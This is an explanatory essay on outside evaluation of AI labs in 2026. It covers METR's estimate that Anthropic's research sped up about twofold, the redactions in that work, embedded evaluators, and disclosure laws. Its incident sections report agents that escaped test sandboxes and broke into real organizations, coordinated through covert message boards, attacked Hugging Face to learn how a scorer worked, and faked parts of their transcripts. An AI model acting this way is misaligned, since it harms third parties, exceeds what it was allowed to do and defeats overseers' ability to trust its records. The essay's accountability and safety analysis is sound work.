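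Anthropic had some basis for its wording, because it thought the true figure was more likely to be below its estimate than above it. It is much harder to see why it had to keep the uncertainty private. Knowing that a rival's research might have sped up by slightly more than a factor of 2 would not help another company build anything. Anthropic also let this material come out in November, even though it could have redacted any non-public information from METR's work. The material might have become less sensitive in those three months, but more likely Anthropic could safely have published it in August.

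One METR researcher had already argued from published figures that AI was having a large effect (Kwa 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used standard economic models to estimate what this implied for a researcher's total output, and in every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled it. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when AI writes much of it, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

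An increase in output per researcher does not speed up progress by the same factor. For example, a project might take ten days, with four spent programming and six spent waiting for a model to train. If AI made the programming eight times faster, the project would take six and a half days, which is only about 1.5 times as fast.

### METR's estimate

METR made its own estimate from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's version of this index, the AECI, is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

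That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it reflects only the possible error in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks was distributed. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

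When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible readings of the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. For example, if scores hypothetically rise by 19 points a year now, progress is 1.9 times as fast as when they rose by 10 points a year, but only 1.4 times as fast if the earlier rate was really 13.5. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the trend for Anthropic alone could be the better guide to real progress at the company.

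Mowshowitz writes that adding the recent internal models raised the main estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published in a system card, to about 1.9. This was a modest change, and the internal models mattered more for interpreting the trend. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The newer internal scores made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR also knew when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the others.

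Based on all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and may not extend to open-ended work such as deciding which experiment to try next. AP (2026) left out some of this detail when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

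### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computers. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

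If progress had doubled in speed and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.8 times the old rate. So on METR's central guesses, AI might still not have been doubling the speed of Anthropic's research in October. However, the 80% is subjective, and METR called it substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

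In the interviews, one researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, which discouraged some experiments, and that they now tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that they worked about 12 times as fast with the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff answered with emoji reactions, and employees' sense of their own speed is a poor measure of how much faster the company produces better models.

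| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster employees felt at their own work | Informal polls at Anthropic |
| 8 times | Code merged per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 | Anthropic's public statement |
| More than 2 times | A researcher's total output with coding agents | Kwa's inference from the figure for code |
| 1.97 times | The acceleration implied by one leading indicator | METR's calculation from the private report |
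| 1.9 times | The growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | METR's main analysis |

These figures measure different things, so they do not contradict one another. But a company that wanted to seem impressive or cautious could choose the figure that suited it. METR's access was valuable partly because METR saw the internal figures together and could explain why the largest ones were weak evidence of overall progress.

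METR's finding also affects how long its October review remains useful. In that review, METR agreed that the risk from misalignment was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. If those abilities are improving twice as fast as before, that conclusion could be out of date before Anthropic publishes its next risk report, even though the reports come out every three to six months.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

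Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the key evidence behind them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

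This is a stronger reason for redacting than ordinary commercial secrecy. An account of how a leading company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and someone worried about the pace of AI development should not want that. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more for a given passage. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

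Readers have to rely on METR most when judging whether acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent it, but Anthropic redacted the discussion of specific bottlenecks. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, argue with METR's assumptions and arrive at 1.4 or 2.9, but they can't test the claim about bottlenecks in a similar way, although it matters more for deciding whether governments need to act soon.

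Mowshowitz suspects that METR published only the part of its case that it was allowed to, and that the hidden evidence is stronger. He may be right, since METR called the hidden evidence the most informative. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. Seeing the missing material could therefore make a careful reader either more or less sure of the conclusion. METR's list of what it could and could not discuss helps, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

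Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without showing it to the company's competitors, and Anthropic would not decide what they saw.

### The terms for evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started, and said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

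EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only of sensitive information in categories defined in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

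| | Review of the misalignment section | Work on acceleration | Terms announced on October 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR can see | The internal report | The internal report, internal data and staff interviews | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| What Anthropic can do to the text | Veto it or redact any part | Redact any non-public information | Redact material in predefined categories |

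The first two columns don't isolate the effect of access, because the reviews dealt with different sections of the report and the work on acceleration took far more time. METR might have found just as large a difference between the public and private text on misalignment if it had spent eleven weeks on that section. A proper comparison would give two teams the same section and let only one of them consult staff and records.

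The reviews show that a company's formal power over a text poorly predicts how much it will remove. Anthropic had the most power over the October review but redacted nothing. The work on acceleration used much more sensitive information, and Anthropic cut a great deal of it. Deeper access can therefore widen the gap between what an evaluator knows and what the public can check.

The new terms may not narrow that gap much. Anthropic considers details of computing power and training too commercially sensitive to share, and much of the evidence about accelerating research consists of such details. If the predefined categories cover that evidence, METR could repeat its assessment under the new terms and have the same passages redacted. Letting an outsider settle disputed redactions would help more than narrowing the categories, because Anthropic would no longer be judging its own claims to secrecy.

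Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges rejects the comparison because METR has nothing like a bank regulator's authority. He was writing in September, before Anthropic published the terms, but his objection still applies under them, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

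Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well, although Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free access to Anthropic's models to analyze data for its work on acceleration. METR could probably pay for this access with the donations it has received, which would remove an easy criticism.

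Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require a model's weights, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. No other evaluator has yet published an assessment of acceleration based on the internal data METR used. A second team with the same access could at least show whether the estimate of about 2 depends on METR's judgment, even if the public never saw the evidence.

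Anthropic has set December 15, 2026, as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

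## Security incidents that companies disclosed in 2026

Amodei proposed that evaluators inside Anthropic report incidents, among other jobs. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. The public learned of this from the two companies and, in one case, from the organization under attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack but did not know which model the agent system used.

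Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with the usual filters off, when the agents escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI wrote that they had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. It called these findings preliminary. A week later, it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services.

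In a technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that agents had been leaving one another notes on an internal software service since May. In late May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on July 4, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI fixed the weakness that had allowed this and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

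The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The July 21 notice alone gave readers no reason to think the problems went back to May.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30.

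All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further in.
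- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed an intrusion. Without Anthropic's search, the intrusions might never have been discovered. The company deserves credit for searching, but it started only after OpenAI's announcement, and the oldest intrusion dated from April.

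### The transcripts that the first search missed

The July count was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, explains that the company had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR, scanned them, and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January 2026.

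Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That result is reassuring, but it is hard to say how reassuring. Finding four known cases again is a weak test of a search, because a method that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7^4). Anthropic also designed the search after it knew what the four looked like. The company counted only cases of "similar or worse severity," so there may also be milder ones.

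Anthropic found the fourth incident itself while preparing for METR's review. Having to hand over a full set of records probably led someone to check whether the set was complete. Otherwise, the gap might have lasted much longer, though a later internal check might also have found it. The episode also shows a weakness of outside review, because if Anthropic had sent METR only the transcripts from its first search, METR could have studied them for weeks without learning that any were missing.

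### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. Anthropic argued that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. But it also said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what the company wanted, whatever the model believed.

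Anthropic had partly moved away from this view by August 31. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it lists two alignment problems alongside the security failure and admits that its monitoring of its agents had largely left out tests run by third parties. In September, it withdrew the July explanation.

| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | A mistake in the test setup | The mistake, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
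| Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation | A real belief that turned out to be false | At least partly the result of biased reasoning |
| The research model's decision to stop | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck |

For the new assessment, researchers mainly read records of the models' actions and written reasoning, but they also ran experiments. They restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it had seen. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the history, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Something about the task or the model's earlier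 reasoning seems to have pushed it toward the convenient conclusion that they were not.

When the researchers used the same method to rerun the internal model from the middle of its attack, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. This weakened the most encouraging finding in the July notice. Opus 4.7 looked somewhat better than before, because it attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorized the attack.

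Anthropic now says that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of what the model had written. The mistake was avoidable, since researchers already knew that a chain of thought can be misleading. The first explanation was also the one that made the company's models look better. But Anthropic had marked it as its current understanding, and waiting six weeks to be sure of the cause would have left everyone else uninformed. It would have been better to disclose the facts in July without making claims about what the models believed.

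The correction is still Anthropic's account of its own models. But the company released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check that part of the analysis against it.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry continued. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at the company's offices between July 29 and August 16. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

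They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and some 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets have this flaw. The agents had worked out the secret answers within hours, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not earned. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said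 in July that they were after the solutions. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time joined in, although they recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR searched for cases of agents considering whether to alert a human and found only three to six, all brief, according to the newsletter Platformer.

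Agents had also faked parts of their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one command's recorded output differed from what the command had produced. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and they saw no sign that any agent had faked output to hide something important. But every inquiry described here depends on transcripts, and a more skillful forgery would be harder to find.

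### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the behavior. The period excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Because none of the questions covered the quality of OpenAI's response, Wijk and colleagues did not judge the decision to continue the test after the June alarm.

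OpenAI also selected the transcripts. For the first two visits it supplied about 285, chosen for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to test whether a company has handed over everything, but it works only if the outsider has a second set of records to compare with the first.

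The investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. This caveat worries me most, because future incidents will probably produce even more text.

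OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

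On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a full investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list includes running every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the main model or the training data. They could describe in detail what the agents did, but not how training had produced that behavior.

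Some readers blamed OpenAI for this. A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to its "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates a plane crash. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted what the investigators could see, and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

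### No METR report yet on Anthropic's incidents

The written terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic look stronger. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. In July, while the two were still negotiating, Anthropic also talked about letting METR query the models involved. The first term is eight weeks and can be extended if both agree.

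Eight weeks from the September announcement would have ended in early November. METR's list of updates in late November contained no report on these incidents, and its home page on December 5 featured the OpenAI investigation but nothing comparable on Anthropic. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was separate and relied only on Anthropic's risk report. METR may need more time. Until it publishes, nearly everything the public knows about why Claude attacked these organizations comes from Anthropic.

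### What an outsider with only an API could have found

| Fact | Who was in a position to find it |
|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its own logs |
| OpenAI's agents had left messages on public websites | Anyone who looked at the right sites |
| Staff had let a test continue after an alarm in June | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts | Anthropic, or a reviewer with its full records |
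| Mythos 5 will sometimes attack targets outside its task | A tester with access to Mythos 5 and a suitable exercise |

API access would have helped outsiders with only the last of these. The others are facts about past events, and outsiders can't learn what other copies of a model did in a test months ago by querying the model.

People with no special access found some of the traces. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that six research groups said OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least 10 websites that the company had not disclosed. Anthropic did not name the malicious package in its July notice, but a member of an online group that hunts for such traces identified it, according to Hakan (2026) in the newsletter *Edition 14*. These people searched the open web, which works only when agents leave traces there.

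It is less clear whether an API tester could have predicted the behavior. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 similar exercises would have had about a 96% chance of never seeing the behavior. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its stated limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. A tester would have learned more from a few dozen runs of an exercise like that than from thousands of ordinary runs.

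Nobody at Anthropic had thought to run that exercise before the incidents, and an outsider might not have either. Now that the company has described it, others can build their own version, preferably in a sealed simulation. They would need a model without the usual safeguards, since Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Mythos 5 runs without those safeguards, but only selected partners can use it.

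Filters also hinder investigations of attacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers instead. OpenAI's investigators ran into the same problem, and OpenAI switched the filters off for them.

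## Laws that require publication and rules that require access

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided what the public learned about their models' break-ins, and METR could investigate only on terms the companies accepted. Lawmakers can limit this discretion by requiring companies to publish certain documents, which is the main approach in California and New York. They can also require companies to let outsiders examine their models, which the European Union has tried to do.

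### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, as Center Forward (2026) notes. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

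- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
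- tell that office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

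A system card can serve as the release report, so the leading companies were already publishing much of what the law requires. The main change is that the state's attorney general can now sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to follow its own framework and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

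SB 53 does not require companies to give outsiders access. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the company chooses that approach. If it promises outside tests, that promise is enforceable until the company changes the framework, which it can do as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise little. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

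Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than METR's pilot, in which readers could not see where companies had removed details. But the company still decides what counts as a trade secret, and no outsider routinely checks those decisions.

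The public does not see the incident reports or the summaries about internal use, because both are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

### A break-in the law did not cover

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

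OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. The part of the law's definition about deception comes closest to applying, since the agents passed covert messages and some faked parts of their records. But OpenAI could have argued that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI itself would have decided whether to file a report.

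For eleven months, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not cover contractors. That gap would not count as an incident either, unless someone had been harmed. It might have breached the company's framework, depending on the wording, but the state would have had to find out about it before it could act.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government the power to verify their claims. This overstates the state's power to verify. The state receives summaries and incident reports, and it can sue, but the law gives it no right to test a model. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

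AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a good argument for starting with publication. It calls mandatory transparency the right first step because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This pace is a reason not to dictate how companies test their models, but a much weaker reason to define incidents narrowly, since a state can require companies to report every serious break-in without telling them how to build a model.

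### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical.

An important difference is New York's 72-hour deadline for companies to report an incident, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It also lists higher thresholds for New York, such as 100 deaths or injuries compared with California's 50. Those figures match the bill that New York's legislature first passed, so they probably predate the amendments. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

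In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must get all the necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

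These audits would give an outsider a legal right to see internal evidence, which SB 53 does not. But the auditor mainly checks compliance, partly with a framework the company wrote, so a company with a weak framework could pass. As Levi and colleagues describe it, the law does not require the auditor to test the model. The company also chooses and hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

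California may follow. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new state laws, one that creates a voluntary scheme for government-approved auditors and one that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to make recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors. In early December, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026) reported on a separate bill to slow AI development and manage its risks.

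Federal action could weaken all of these laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of them under an executive order. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. DLA Piper reports that members of Congress from both parties have released a draft bill under which the federal government would license organizations to audit large developers, so federal rules could require more access than most states do.

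### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

A signatory sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator. It may redact them only where national security law requires. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The EU regulator therefore sees much more than the public, whereas California's officials mostly read the same framework and release reports as everyone else.

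The Code also requires companies to use independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company does not need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot, because METR and similar groups already struggle to meet demand.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
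|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Framework and release reports | Much the same as California | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risks |
| Documents for officials | Incident reports and summaries about internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Access for outside evaluators | Not required | Not required | Required, with exceptions |
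| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | In use, with fines possible under the Act since August 2026 |

The penalties differ widely. The maximum EU fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover is €600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to such a company, but a public lawsuit over a false safety claim might.

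The Code also counts a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident and gives companies five days to report it. That comes closer to covering a case like Hugging Face, but it is less clear how the Code would treat a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

### What "appropriate" access leaves open

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code requires "appropriate" access, information and time for evaluators, but it does not specify which methods they need for which model. The only fairly firm figure it gives is 20 business days for most evaluations. Companies may meet the requirement through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but neither best practice nor the state of the art is always enough.

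Best practice here means methods that model providers generally accept. This makes the minimum partly circular, because if every company gave evaluators only a chat window, that would start to look like best practice. Some details in the Code reduce this circularity. For example, outside evaluators monitoring a model after release should get the version with the fewest safety measures, along with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same access before release, but a company's lawyers might read the Code differently.

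The voluntary standard AEF-1 has a similar gap. It calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying, so the two sides still have to negotiate what is sufficient.

### Three proposed levels of access

To make these negotiations easier, Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels in January 2026. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
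|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, early checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the full chain of thought, and filters on or off | The system prompt, broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, and assurances about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over sampling, and the filters' responses | Detailed settings, and a description of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
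| AL3 | Activations, gradients, retraining toward any goal, and direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the results. But a company may not know how large the jump is until someone has tested the model thoroughly. If it assumes the jump is small, it can give evaluators too little access to prove it wrong.

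The levels should mainly reduce false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability or weakness. At AL1, testers should be able to use the helpful-only model and the chain of thought to find some hidden knowledge and deliberate failures, but because they can only send queries, they will probably find only the more obvious problems.

At AL2, retraining can bring out abilities that prompts miss. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, retraining was the most effective way to recover the abilities of models that underperformed on purpose. Access to token probabilities also makes estimates more precise. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question about a virus. A tester who asks the question 50 times could easily get an estimate anywhere from about 9% to 31%. With token probabilities, the tester could read the 20% directly. Reading the probability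 directly works less well if the model reasons before it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

AL3 should help evaluators find backdoors and other faults that leave few traces in ordinary output. Full transcripts of the company's tests can also show whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The experiments with planted faults give mixed evidence about how much these methods help, so the case for moving from AL1 to AL2 is stronger than the case for AL3.

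More time should also reduce false positives, because evaluators can repeat a surprising result before they report it. But the proposed levels barely differ on time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as too rushed to design their own tests, yet AL1 and AL2 have the same 20-day minimum. Evaluators often get less than that. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the minimum for even the lowest level.

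One kind of access often cannot replace another. A full description of the training data is of little use to a team with three days to read it, and even someone who has seen all the data can still find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries. But a company that cannot offer more time could offer token probabilities instead, since evaluators would then need fewer repeated queries.

### How access limits an auditor's confidence

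An Access Level describes what a company gives an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rates how much confidence readers can place in an audit of a company's safety claims.

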